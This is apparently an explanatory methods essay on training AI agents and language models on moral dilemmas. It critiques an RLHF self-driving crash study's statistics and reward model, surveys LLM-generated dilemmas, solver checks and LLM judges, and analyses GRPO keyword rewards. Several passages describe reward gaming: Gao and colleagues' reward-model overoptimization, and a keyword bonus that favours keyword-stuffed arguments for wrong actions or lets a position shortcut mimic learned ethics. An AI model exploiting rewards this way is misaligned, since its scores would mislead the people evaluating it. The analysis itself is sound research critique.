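The utilitarian agent that learned from preferences matched 42.5 per cent of the test labels. When the researchers removed the reward model and trained directly on the environment's reward, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. The Kantian agent learned to maintain course every time.

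On 40 cases, 42.5 per cent is 17 correct answers. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the textbook margin of error is usually too narrow for small test sets, and they recommend a Wilson or Bayesian interval instead. For a proportion p of n cases, the 95 per cent Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With p = 0.425 and n = 40, the interval runs from 28.5 to 57.8 per cent. Several policies that involve no moral learning score within that range:

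| Policy | Share of the 200 utilitarian labels matched |
|---|---|
| Choose the path with the fewest pedestrians | 100% |
| Always swerve left | 50% |
| Best possible policy that never swerves left | 50% |
| Choose at random | 33% on average |
| Always maintain course | 30% |
| Always swerve right | 20% |

The test score alone therefore can't show that the agent beat random guessing, or that it did worse than always swerving left. The researchers would have needed about 350 test cases to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 42.5 per cent from 50 per cent.

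The agent did not swerve left in any of the 200 scenarios. If the test set had the same mix of labels as the full set, 20 of its 40 cases required a left swerve, so the agent got all 20 wrong and its 17 correct answers came from the other 20. This is only an estimate, because Mbrice and colleagues don't report the mix of test labels.

The agent's lack of left swerves also weakens some of the evidence for self-sacrifice. Mbrice and colleagues report that the agent chose self-sacrifice over minimising casualties in about 50 per cent of scenarios. But an agent that never swerves left must depart from 100 of the 200 labels, whatever its reason, so this figure is not separate evidence about its motives.

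Mbrice and colleagues describe the 90.3 per cent figure as the peak of a training curve. It can't be a share of the 40 test scenarios, because 36 correct answers would be 90 per cent and 37 would be 92.5 per cent, and it can't be a share of 160 or 200 scenarios either. It could come from one batch of 2,048 training decisions, of which 1,849 or 1,850 were correct, or from an average over several measurements. On the matching curve, the agent trained on preferences levels off near 50 per cent, so comparing 50 with 90 is fairer than comparing 42.5 with 90.3. Even so, the 90 per cent is the highest point of a fluctuating curve, so it overstates that agent's typical accuracy.

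Such a large gap is still unlikely to be due to chance. If the agent without the reward model had answered 36 of the 40 test cases correctly, its confidence interval would run from 77 to 96 per cent, far above the other agent's.

The high score shows that a network can learn the codebook's utilitarian rule. The inputs include the number of pedestrians on each path, so the network only has to find the smallest of three numbers, which one line of code could do perfectly. The score has no bearing on whether a car should follow the rule. It also doesn't show why the preference-trained agent failed, because removing the reward model took away both the raters' opinions and any mistakes the model made in learning them.

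Mbrice and colleagues use the Kantian run as a control. They say it isn't evidence of Kantian reasoning, since an agent could ignore its input and still get every answer right, but they claim it rules out a fault in the training software. However, a program that could never choose "swerve left" would also pass. The agent without the reward model did swerve left, so the policy network was capable of it. Neither check would have detected a fault in the reward model, such as a wrong code for left swerves in the preference data. Nothing in the paper points to such a fault, but the missing left swerves are a good reason to look for one.

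### Self-sacrifice and inaction as explanations

Mbrice and colleagues say the raters rewarded apparent heroism and preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to actively redirecting harm. They link this to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from failing to act. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* reports experiments in which people showed this tendency in every domain tested, from littering to euthanasia.

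*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) fitted models to about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions about which of two groups of pedestrians a car should spare in a crash. A model that considered only who the pedestrians were predicted 73.2 per cent of held-out choices. Adding penalties for the car swerving and for pedestrians crossing illegally raised this to 76.3 per cent, and both fitted penalties were large.

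The two raters may well have shared this reluctance to swerve, which would explain why the agent maintained course too often. It doesn't explain why the agent swerved right but never left, since both actions redirect harm. Left was the correct answer in 100 scenarios and right in only 40, so a general reluctance to swerve should still have produced more left swerves than right ones.

Part of the asymmetry could come from how the trained agent chooses. It always takes its most probable action, so if "swerve left" had a probability of 0.33 in every scenario and another action had 0.34, it would never swerve left. Mbrice and colleagues report the chosen actions but not the probabilities, so readers can't tell whether swerving left was slightly less probable than another action or had a probability near zero.

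Self-sacrifice needs separate evidence, because it often requires a swerve. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) asked people whether to sacrifice one passenger or one pedestrian. Staying on course killed the pedestrian in one study and the passenger in the next. About a quarter of participants sacrificed the pedestrian in each study. Reversing the default changed the odds by a factor of 0.87 (95 per cent interval 0.66 to 1.16), so the researchers found no clear effect of inaction. Similarly, participants in the survey for *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* favoured swerving to spare pedestrians at the passengers' risk in 62.5 per cent of cases, and staying in lane in 18.6 per cent.

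These findings make it plausible that the raters approved of self-sacrifice, but they don't support treating it as a form of inaction. Self-sacrifice also fits poorly with the agent's errors, because the utilitarian labels count only pedestrians. Driving into a wall to spare everyone on the road would match the label or tie with it, and an agent loses marks only by hitting more pedestrians than necessary. Mbrice and colleagues don't say which actions they counted as self-sacrifice or publish a tally of the raters' choices, so their account of what the raters wanted rests mainly on what the agent did.

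In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) test directly for omission bias by asking about each case twice. In one example, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. In the first version the friend waits for an instruction, and in the second the friend will go ahead unless someone intervenes. A person who does nothing in both versions accepts opposite outcomes, and they count only this pattern as omission bias.

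The invented crash from earlier, with two people ahead and one on the left, can be reversed in the same way, so that the car is heading for the one person and could swerve into the two. A rater who wants to minimise deaths would choose to swerve only in the original version, while a rater with omission bias would not swerve in either. The preference data for the Ethical Decision Head contain no reported pairs of this kind.

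Replacing the raters with a language model wouldn't necessarily help. Across 218 paired cases, Lee and colleagues found omission bias in 6.3 per cent of answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 55.0 per cent of those from Gemma 3 12B. They had selected cases on which simulated philosophers disagreed, which raised the average rate for eight models to about 30 per cent, from 17 per cent for a random selection.

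Calling this pattern a bias also assumes that outcomes should determine the right choice. An agent that followed the Kantian codebook would maintain course in both versions of every crash. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* describes a related problem with standard dilemmas, in which the utilitarian answer usually requires action, so researchers can't separate moral principles from willingness to act. An agent that has learned a Kantian duty and one that has only learned to do nothing would give the same answers to all 200 scenarios.

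### A reward model with too little data

Alternatively, the reward model may have learned the raters' preferences badly. Mbrice and colleagues report some evidence for this. They cut reward-model updates to a fifth of their original frequency to limit overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data. They also show the reward model's score levelling off while the codebook's measure of utility keeps falling, which they attribute in the caption to overfitting to noise in the preferences. Yet they say in their discussion that the self-sacrificing behaviour is not an artefact of model failure.

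The falling curve can't show whether the reward model made errors or the raters disagreed with the codebook. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied a similar divergence in language models. They trained smaller reward models on labels from a large "gold" reward model, then used the gold model to score the resulting policies. As training continued, the small model's score rose while the gold score eventually fell. Because the gold model supplied both the labels and the final measurement, the gap had to come from errors in the small model. In the crash study, the raters supplied the preferences and the codebook supplied the measurement, so a gap could also come from a real disagreement between the two.

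Mbrice and colleagues don't report the number of preference pairs, but their settings allow an estimate. Two million decisions in batches of 2,048 make about 977 rounds of training. Updating the reward model every 50 rounds gives 19 updates. If each update used one batch of 32 pairs, the reward model was trained on at most 608 different pairs. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of all sizes barely improved on chance with fewer than about 2,000 pairs.

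That threshold comes from language models and may not apply to a reward model with 45 inputs. More data also brings diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as long as the policy can move far enough from its starting point. By that rule, going from 600 comparisons to 60,000 would increase the gain by only about 31 per cent.

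Agrawal and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because their neural network used 42 inputs to describe each crash. It outperformed simpler models only when trained on more than about 100,000 decisions. Models that gave each character a fixed weight did well with the amount of data a large laboratory experiment would produce. With a few hundred preferences, a weighted sum would therefore have been a sensible alternative to a neural reward model, and researchers could have read the weight on left swerves directly.

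### Data that would separate the explanations

The simplest check is to count the raters' choices. If they often preferred a left swerve when it hit fewer people, the agent failed to learn that preference. If they almost always rejected left swerves but accepted right ones, the agent learned their preferences accurately, and the researchers would need to find out how the left-hand paths differed.

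Holding back some preference pairs would show whether the reward model can predict choices it wasn't trained on. Accuracy near 50 per cent would mean it had learned little. High accuracy but a low score against the codebook would suggest that the raters disagreed with the utilitarian rule.

The researchers could also borrow Gao and colleagues' design by using the utilitarian rule to choose the preferred option in every pair, keeping the number of pairs the same and training the agent again. If the agent then scored around 90 per cent, there was enough data and the raters' preferences probably caused the original failure. If it still never swerved left, the cause would be too little data or a software fault.

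The researchers could isolate the problem with direction by swapping all the left and right features in the scenarios. An agent that responds to the people on each path should then swap its left and right swerves. An agent that still refused to swerve left would be responding to the direction itself.

Whether the preferences are typical is a separate question, which would need more raters. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, asked 325 people to judge crashes as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. People who imagined themselves as pedestrians were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who imagined themselves as passengers were the least willing. In the one-against-one crash that Frank and colleagues used, 21.5 per cent of people sacrificed the pedestrian under time pressure,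 compared with 36.5 per cent of those with longer to think. Two raters who imagined themselves in the car, or who worked quickly, could therefore produce quite different training data from two who didn't. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their finding concerns only these two people, although they claim in their abstract that RLHF learns ethics "as humans live it".

### Checks for other small studies

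Readers often have to do the statistics themselves. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reports that only 16 per cent of more than 400 published benchmark papers include any. Readers can start by converting each percentage into a number of cases. If a percentage doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, it must come from something other than a single pass through the test set.

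A reader should then use the label counts to work out baseline scores for always choosing the most common label, guessing at random, and applying the simplest rule that the inputs allow. Accuracy for each label also matters, because an average can hide the fact that the agent never takes a particular action.

Even a perfect score needs a confidence interval. An agent that answers all 40 cases correctly could still have a true error rate of almost 9 per cent, according to the Wilson formula, though the textbook formula would put the margin of error at zero. When a study compares two agents, both should face the same cases at the same stage of training. Arawjo recommends analysing the difference case by case, which cancels out variation in difficulty. Reinforcement learning also depends on random starting values, so researchers should repeat the training and report every run. Mbrice and colleagues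 don't say how many runs they made.

Finally, the number of raters matters as well as the number of judgements. Bowyer and colleagues warn that related questions, such as several about the same passage of text, carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Judgements from one rater are related in a similar way. Six hundred preferences from two people can describe those two in detail, but they reveal very little about how much a third person would differ.

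## Generating dilemmas by machine and checking them

Mbrice and colleagues produced 200 crash scenarios through repeated rounds of writing, grading and revision. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate 1,100 dilemmas, ten per request. When dilemmas are this easy to generate, most of the work is checking whether they are good.

The researcher first decides what should vary. For crashes, this might be four arrangements of people on the paths, three speeds, three levels of certainty about the harm, and legal or illegal crossing, which makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. For each combination, the researcher prompts a language model to write a scenario with its options. The researcher then removes broken or easy cases, labels the rest, and compares them with material written by people. The initial choice of features limits the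 later steps, because filtering can't add a feature that was left out, such as braking.

### Where the conflicts come from

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, used a grid of this kind to create hard cases for testing whether language models can predict their own decisions. Their grid crosses six moral conflicts (loyalty against truth, for example) with five relationships, five settings and five complications, such as an outcome that is only probable. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote one two-option dilemma for each of the 750 combinations. The grid ensures that the dataset includes unusual combinations that a model might never produce if simply asked for 750 dilemmas.

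To find the hard ones, the team asked three models how likely they were to choose each option, five times per dilemma, and averaged each model's answers. They then calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three judges' distributions P₁, P₂ and P₃ lie from their mean M:

JSD = ⅓ [KL(P₁‖M) + KL(P₂‖M) + KL(P₃‖M)]

KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the judges' probabilities for option A are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.25 with natural logarithms. If they are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, it is about 0.13. The team kept the 196 of the 750 dilemmas with a divergence above 0.2.

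If all three judges answer 0.5, the divergence is zero and the filter discards the dilemma, even though every judge found it perfectly balanced. The filter selects cases on which models confidently contradict one another, which they may do because the story is muddled and each model interpreted it differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the three judges, so any hint it wrote into a story could have influenced its own verdict.

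Anantaprayoon and colleagues used categories instead of a grid. To train a model to negotiate between opposing goals, they asked Gemini 3 Pro for professional dilemmas (30 per cent), personal ones (40 per cent) and small everyday ones (30 per cent). In one professional case, two critical patients need the same ventilator. Each request included as many of the earlier dilemmas as Gemini could take in, with an instruction to avoid their themes. This discourages repetition, but nobody can predict which conflicts Gemini will cover. They found minor syntax errors in a small share of the prompts. They also suspect that some scenarios were too easy, because the model they were training reached high scores early.

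Neither method supplies a label. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) create labels in *MET* by choosing the answer first and then having a model write text that makes it correct. For their training method, MET-D, they compiled a list of values from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, and drew three at random for each side of a conflict. The model Qwen3-32B wrote a scenario around these values, then five character descriptions, each written so that the character's answer would be yes, no or ambiguous. This produced 500 scenarios and 2,500 labelled descriptions in each language.

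In one case in the same format, a fire chief thought he could take home wood from trees that off-duty firefighters had felled. The question is whether a particular character would find it acceptable to punish him. The character believes in strict ethics for public servants but also in forgiving honest mistakes, so the label is "ambiguous".

The invented crash from earlier sections, with two people ahead and one on the left, would work in the same way. A character who cares only about the number of people hurt would accept the left swerve. One who refuses to steer towards a bystander would reject it, and one who holds both views equally strongly would be torn. Nobody has to settle the ethics to write these labels, because they record what the character would accept. For the same reason, an agent trained on them learns to apply the values it is given, but not which values a car should have.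 The labels also depend on the model having written each character as instructed, which a person can check by reading a sample.

The last approach takes conflicts from existing books and films. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) used Gemma-4 31B to extract 185 candidate dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, 88 of them from *Les Misérables*. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) drew about half of its 307 dilemmas from film synopses. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) took 39 moral principles from Michael Sandel's book *Justice* and used language models to write new questions about them, so that the tested models would not have seen the questions before.

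Characters in novels usually have motives and a history, which a two-sentence prompt lacks. But the four novels are all Western and reflect the views of their time on class, gender and religion. Language models were probably also trained on *Les Misérables* and on plenty of commentary about whether Jean Valjean should have stolen the bread.

| Method | Source of the conflict | Filter | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
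| Grid | 750 combinations of four features | Three models must disagree; 196 kept | None |
| Categories | Three categories, with earlier outputs to avoid | Instructions in the prompt | None |
| Character descriptions (MET-D) | Randomly drawn values | Equal mix of six topics | Yes, no or ambiguous, fixed by the character |
| Novels | 185 extracts from four books | Logic solver; 156 kept | None |

None of these datasets is about traffic. MET-D's six topics are government, medicine, business, journalism, education and technology, and the grid's settings are similar. Researchers could use any of these methods to build a driving dataset, but they would have to choose the features themselves.

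### Testing whether a conflict is real

A story can look like a dilemma and still have an easy way out. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues test for this with Z3, a solver that searches for a combination of true and false values that makes a set of logical statements true. The model that extracts a dilemma also writes it as three formulas. The premise P states the facts, and D₁ and D₂ state the two duties. The dilemma passes if it meets three conditions:

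1. P and D₁ can be true together.
2. P and D₂ can be true together.
3. P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all be true together.

Suppose you have promised to meet a friend at the station at noon, and on the way you see a swimmer drowning. Let K mean that you reach the station by noon and R that you rescue the swimmer. You don't have time for both, so the premise is "not both K and R". The first duty is K, and the second is R. The solver has four combinations to consider:

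| K: you reach the station | R: you rescue the swimmer | Fits the premise | Duties met |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | No | Both |
| True | False | Yes | Promise only |
| False | True | Yes | Rescue only |
| False | False | Yes | Neither |

The dilemma passes the check because keeping the promise or making the rescue is consistent with the premise, but doing both contradicts it.

Now suppose you promised only that someone would collect your friend, and a neighbour is free to drive to the station. Let N mean that the neighbour collects her. You still can't do both K and R, but the first duty is now "K or N". If K is false while N and R are true, the premise holds, your friend gets her lift and the swimmer survives. The third condition fails, so the solver rejects the case as a false dilemma.

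Of the 185 candidates from novels, 156 (84.3 per cent) passed. In a first batch of 130 synthetic dilemmas, 101 (77.7 per cent) passed. In another 20 (15.4 per cent), the solver could satisfy both duties at once, so the model had not encoded a real conflict. The other nine had faulty encodings, usually because the premise already ruled out one of the duties.

The gap of nearly seven points doesn't show that novels are the better source, because it could easily arise by chance in samples of this size. Seven of the 20 non-conflicts also had an empty premise. If the model left out the facts that made the duties incompatible, the story itself may have been a good dilemma.

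### What a pass leaves open

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that the solver checks only the formulas, not the story. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) points out that an argument can be translated into logic only if its premises and conclusions correspond unambiguously to formulas, and that moral reasoning doesn't easily meet this requirement.

It is easy to make mistakes in the translation. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave their model an extraction prompt with a worked example about a man who steals bread for a starving child. The premise includes the theft as a fact, which contradicts the second duty, that he does not steal the bread. The example would therefore fail the second condition of the researchers' own test. Leaving the theft out of the premise would fix this, because both choices would remain open.

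A false dilemma can also pass. Where the values logically conflict, the prompt advises the model to write one duty as X and the other as not X. No solver can satisfy both, whatever the story is about. The model could make the station story pass as a dilemma by leaving out the neighbour and writing the duties as "go to the station" and "don't go to the station". The pass rate therefore partly measures how well the model follows formatting instructions.

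The same problem would affect crashes. The invented crash passes the check if the formulas allow only three actions (maintain course, swerve left, swerve right) and the duties are "don't hit the people ahead" and "don't steer into anyone". If a fourth action, "brake in time", is added, it satisfies both duties and there is no longer a dilemma. Logic can't settle whether the car really could have braked in time, but a driving simulator could, given the speed, the distance and the road surface. For traffic, then, researchers can at least partly test whether a premise is realistic.

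A case can also pass the check without being difficult. The drowning swimmer case passes, although almost everyone would break the promise, because the encoding treats each duty as absolute and can't express that one matters more than another. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest a version with weights, in which the solver would give up the less important duty. Someone would then have to choose the weights, which amounts to labelling the dilemma.

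Naphade and colleagues' filter would probably remove the drowning-swimmer case, since all three judges would choose the rescue. It might keep a muddled story whose duties don't conflict, which the solver could reject. It would make sense to run both filters, though neither team did.

### Comparing the variety of the two sources

A large set of dilemmas is of little use if they differ only in the names. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared the variety of their novel extracts with that of 72 synthetic dilemmas. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, using three embedding models, and calculated two measures on samples of 25 dilemmas. The Vendi score estimates how many clearly different items a sample contains, from 1 if all are identical to 25 if none resemble each other. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions the embeddings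 spread across.

| Measure and source | bge | unixcoder | gemini-embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score, novels | 4.39 | 6.97 | 3.27 |
| Vendi score, synthetic | 6.48 | 7.96 | 3.78 |
| Effective rank, novels | 22.63 | 23.19 | 22.20 |
| Effective rank, synthetic | 22.19 | 22.85 | 22.07 |

The synthetic dilemmas have the higher Vendi score with every embedding model, but the novels have the higher effective rank. The differences in rank are tiny, and the confidence intervals overlap each time. For gemini-embedding, the intervals are 21.68 to 22.72 for the novels and 21.39 to 22.74 for the synthetic set. Effective rank can't exceed the sample size of 25, so both sources are close to the maximum, where the measure can hardly separate them.

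The synthetic set also names more distinct values (31 against 25). On this evidence, machine-written dilemmas are no less varied than extracts from four novels, but this is a weak comparison because nearly half the extracts come from one book. Embeddings capture a text's setting and vocabulary as well as its moral structure, so the same conflict set in a hospital and on a spaceship may count as two different dilemmas. Counting the combinations of values and complications, as a grid allows, would check variety more directly.

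### Letting a model supply the labels

Using a model to judge the dilemmas as well can save a lot of human work. Choi and colleagues collected five human answers for each of their 307 dilemmas, 1,535 in total. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had a model compare arguments about their dilemmas 56 times for each of 780 prompts. That makes nearly 44,000 judgements in a single pass through the data, more than a university could practically collect from people.

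The risk is that the judge's own preferences become the label. Choi and colleagues' study gives some idea of how large this effect might be. They added two options to each dilemma: a compromise between the original two, and a "reframed" option that changes the terms of the conflict, for instance by bringing in someone the story had ignored. Graduate students and graduates wrote the extra options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. People and 15 language models then chose among the four options.

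| Who chose | Chose an added option when people wrote it | Chose an added option when GPT-5 wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Other closed models | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| Open models | 34.5% | 75.1% |
| All 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

People chose the added options about equally often regardless of who wrote them, but the models chose them twice as often when GPT-5 was the author. Models from other companies shifted almost as much as GPT-5 did, so a preference for its own writing can't fully explain the increase. The models may all favour a certain kind of prose, or the explicit trade-offs that GPT-5 tends to write.

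Choi and colleagues warn against a causal reading because the two groups of options belonged to different dilemmas. If GPT-5 got the dilemmas that most needed a compromise, its options would have been more popular anyway. However, people answered the same dilemmas and their choices barely differed between the two groups, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A cleaner experiment would give every dilemma both a human and a machine version of each option. Until someone runs it, researchers who use a model as a judge should avoid pairs in which a person wrote one option and a model wrote the other, since the model's label might only reflect who wrote each option.

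GPT-5's options may also have been better. In a separate comparison on 100 cases, evaluators preferred its compromises to those from other sources 58.0 per cent of the time, against 29.3 per cent for human compromises. For reframed options, they preferred GPT-5's 67.7 per cent of the time and the human ones 23.7 per cent. GPT-5's advantage nearly disappeared when evaluators judged only whether a reframed option was feasible (43.8 against 43.0 per cent), and Qwen 3.5 122B did worse than people, at 33.8 per cent. Machine-written options tend to state a neat principle that would be hard to carry out. Feasibility matters more than neatness in driving, because an option has to be physically possible within a second or two.

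The human answers give some reason to doubt two-option labels in general, because in roughly three cases out of five, people chose neither original option when they had others. Choi and colleagues found an exception in film-based dilemmas about safety and security, where the added options were seldom popular. Two-option labels may therefore be less of a problem for crashes than for disputes between friends.

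Earlier conversation can also affect how a model labels a case. Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on moral dilemmas and safety questions, then asked again after ten rounds of debate. GPT-5's stated view changed in 54.7 per cent of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9 per cent. Labelling differs from debate, and the shifts were smaller when models only read political texts (13.5 per cent for GPT-5). Still, a researcher who has a model label hundreds of dilemmas in one long conversation can't be sure that it judged the last case by the same standards as the first. Starting a new conversation for each dilemma removes the problem with little extra effort.

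### Auditing the labels

An audit needs a random sample of the machine-labelled cases and several people to label it without seeing the model's answers. Suppose a model has labelled 2,500 dilemmas, and people agree with it on 170 of a sample of 200. The agreement rate is 85 per cent (95 per cent Wilson interval 79 to 89), so people would disagree with between about 270 and 515 of the 2,500 labels. A much smaller sample leaves more uncertainty. Even with perfect agreement on the 32 cases that Aijaz and colleagues' ethicists checked, the true error rate could still be almost 11 per cent.

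A judge's average accuracy can hide poor results on close cases, which matter most. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested two judges on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that people had already rated for quality. Where people strongly preferred one argument, the smaller judge picked it 93.3 per cent of the time. Where people were nearly split, it picked the slight favourite 55.0 per cent of the time, little better than chance. The larger judge's figures were 95.0 and 57.1 per cent. These figures exclude pairs on which the judge gave no consistent answer. On the close pairs, the smaller judge changed its preference 35.1 per cent of the time when the researchers reversed the order of the arguments.

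The test concerned the quality of arguments, but Russo and colleagues found the same weakness in models' moral verdicts on everyday conflicts. Because people tend to disagree about dilemmas, auditors should report agreement on contested cases separately. They should also show the model each case twice, reversing the order of the options the second time.

People disagree with each other on contested cases, so a mismatch between a person and a model isn't necessarily a mistake. It is fairer to compare the model's agreement with people to the agreement between two people. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did this for their larger judge model, using arguments rated by three experts. The judge's correlation with the experts was between 0.45 and 0.47, and the experts' correlations with each other ranged from 0.43 to 0.55, so by this standard the judge was about as good as another expert.

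The direction of the mismatches matters as much as their number. If the 30 disagreements in the sample of 200 have no consistent direction, they add noise, which more data will partly average out. If in 27 of them the model chose a compromise where people chose a side, additional machine labels will repeat that bias and the agent will learn it. A researcher who finds such a pattern can discard that class of label or have people label those cases. A bias towards compromise is worth checking for because Choi and colleagues found that when most people chose one of the two original options, the models on average did so only half the time.

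### Training on generated text again and again

Rare kinds of dilemma can also disappear by chance when each model trains on text written by the previous one. If a kind of dilemma makes up one in 750 of a model's output, a sample of 750 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. If the next model trains only on that sample, it has no examples of that kind to learn from, and later rounds are unlikely to bring it back. Rare cases disappear even faster when a model favours its most probable outputs.

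De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues give one reason for turning to novels: models collapse when they train on recursively generated data, as Shumailov and colleagues reported in a 2024 *Nature* paper. There is much less evidence that this happens with moral dilemmas. The comparison between novels and synthetic dilemmas found no clear loss of variety, but it covers only one round of generation, by a model that had learned largely from human writing.

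The methods above offer some protection. Researchers who use a grid request every combination in every round, so none is dropped at the writing stage, although a filter may still remove it. Giving the model a list of earlier outputs discourages repetition within one dataset but doesn't add conflicts that the model never proposes. New human material, such as forum posts or crash reports, can add those. None of these projects has tested for lost variety directly by training a model on one set of dilemmas, having it write the next, and counting the kinds of conflict that remain after each round.

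## Training language models on written dilemmas

Once researchers have a set of written dilemmas, they have to decide what to reward. With a crash network that picks one of three actions, they have little choice, because the action is its only output. But a language model usually writes a few hundred words of reasoning before giving a decision, so they can reward the decision, the reasoning or the overall quality of the argument.

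### How a written answer earns a reward

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its policy is the probability it gives to each possible next token. Suppose the prompt describes the invented crash, with two people ahead, one on the left and three on the right. The model writes four answers, of which two end with "swerve left", one with "maintain course" and one with "swerve right". If the label is utilitarian and the reward is 1 for the labelled action, the two "swerve left" answers score 1 and the others score 0, so the average is 0.5. GRPO then makes every token in the "swerve left" answers more likely and every token in the other two less likely.

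The update also changes the reasoning, even though the score depended only on the last line. If a high-scoring answer argued for going left because cars should always go left, that argument becomes more likely too. Over thousands of varied dilemmas, bad arguments should become less likely because they often lead to the wrong action. With about a hundred dilemmas and two options in each, a bad argument can easily lead to the right action half the time.

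Scoring the reasoning directly could prevent this, but the researcher then needs a way to recognise good reasoning, such as a list of keywords or a second model that acts as a judge. Rewarding the quality of the argument removes the need for a label, since the judge only has to decide which of two answers is better argued. This suits dilemmas on which people disagree, but the judge can prefer a well-written case for a terrible action.

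### Rewarding the decision and some of the reasoning

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) reward mainly the decision. They took 680 two-option scenarios from MoralChoice on which human annotators had disagreed. For each scenario, they prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist in turn, and each time to pick an action after reasoning. This produced 2,040 labelled pieces of reasoning. They chose not to start from an action and ask which framework could justify it, because the reasoning would then only justify a choice already made.

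In one scenario, a soldier finds a wounded enemy who cannot fight now but soon will. The utilitarian label is to kill him, and both other labels are to refuse. A utilitarian could dispute this, since armies that kill the wounded give their enemies a reason never to surrender. The labels record how Claude applies each framework, and An and Du do not report that any person checked them.

All three labels agree in most of the scenarios. An and Du kept the 171 in which they don't, used the first 119 for training and tested on the last 50. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. It first imitated examples from all three frameworks, mainly to learn the answer format. GRPO then trained a separate copy for each framework for up to 150 steps, with four answers per prompt. The reward for an answer is

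R_total = R_align + min(0.3 × k, 2.0)

R_align is +3 if the action matches the label, −1 if it doesn't, and −3 if a program can't identify a decision. The variable k is the number of the framework's keywords that appear in the reasoning.

If the deontological model's answer to the soldier's dilemma is a refusal to kill and contains two keywords, it earns 3 + 0.6 = 3.6. If the answer is a decision to kill but contains seven keywords, it earns −1 + 2 = 1, because the cap reduces the keyword score from 2.1 (7 × 0.3) to 2.0.

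An and Du argue that the cap prevents superficial alignment, in which the reasoning contains the right words but the decision is wrong. A correct decision does always earn more than a wrong one, at least 3 compared with at most 1. But GRPO compares answers within a group of four, and sometimes all four reach the same decision. If all four favour killing and contain 0, 2, 3 and 7 keywords, their rewards are −1.0, −0.4, −0.1 and 1.0, with an average of −0.125. The answer with seven keywords is far above the average, so training makes keyword-filled arguments for killing more likely.

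A model that chooses one option 80 per cent of the time will make the same decision in all four answers in about 41 per cent of groups. In those groups, only the keywords can make the answers' rewards differ. The program also checks only whether a word appears, so if "duty" is on the list, a sentence that dismisses a duty gets the same reward as one that applies it.

### What a score of 0.964 means

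An and Du report these scores on the 50 test scenarios:

| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Best utilitarian model | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Best deontological model | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Training for virtue ethics only lowered the virtue score, so the best virtue model was the one they started with.

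A score of 0.964 doesn't mean that the model matched 96.4 per cent of the labels. An and Du first calculate s, the share of a framework's labels that the model matches, and then convert the three shares into scores that add up to 1:

score for framework f = exp(s_f / τ) / [exp(s_util / τ) + exp(s_deont / τ) + exp(s_virtue / τ)]

The constant τ controls how much the formula magnifies differences. The utilitarian score is about 69 times the deontological one, and since the share of labels matched can't exceed 1, τ can be at most about 0.24. If τ were 0.15, the model would have matched the utilitarian labels 63 percentage points more often than the deontological ones, but if τ were 0.05, a lead of 21 points would produce the same score. Without knowing τ, readers can't check the 0.964 score by converting it into a number of correct answers.

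A policy that always chose the second option, with no moral reasoning, could also score well. The second option is the utilitarian label in 41.3 per cent of scenarios, the deontological label in 25.1 per cent and the virtue ethics label in 28.2 per cent. If these shares hold for all 680 scenarios, the differences must come from the quarter in which the frameworks disagree. Within that quarter, this policy would match the utilitarian labels about 64 percentage points more often than the deontological ones and 52 points more often than the virtue ethics ones. With τ at 0.15, it would score 0.957 for utilitarianism, 0.013 for deontology and 0.030 for virtue ethics, very close to the trained utilitarian model's scores.

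That value of τ is chosen to produce a close match, so the calculation makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that the model learned a shortcut. In the scenarios that An and Du print, the first option is to hold back (refuse to kill, keep shouting commands, refuse to assist a suicide) and the second is to act. A model that had learned to take drastic action would look utilitarian on such cases. Swapping the options would show whether the model chooses by position, but detecting a habit of drastic action would require cases in which holding back leads to the better outcome.

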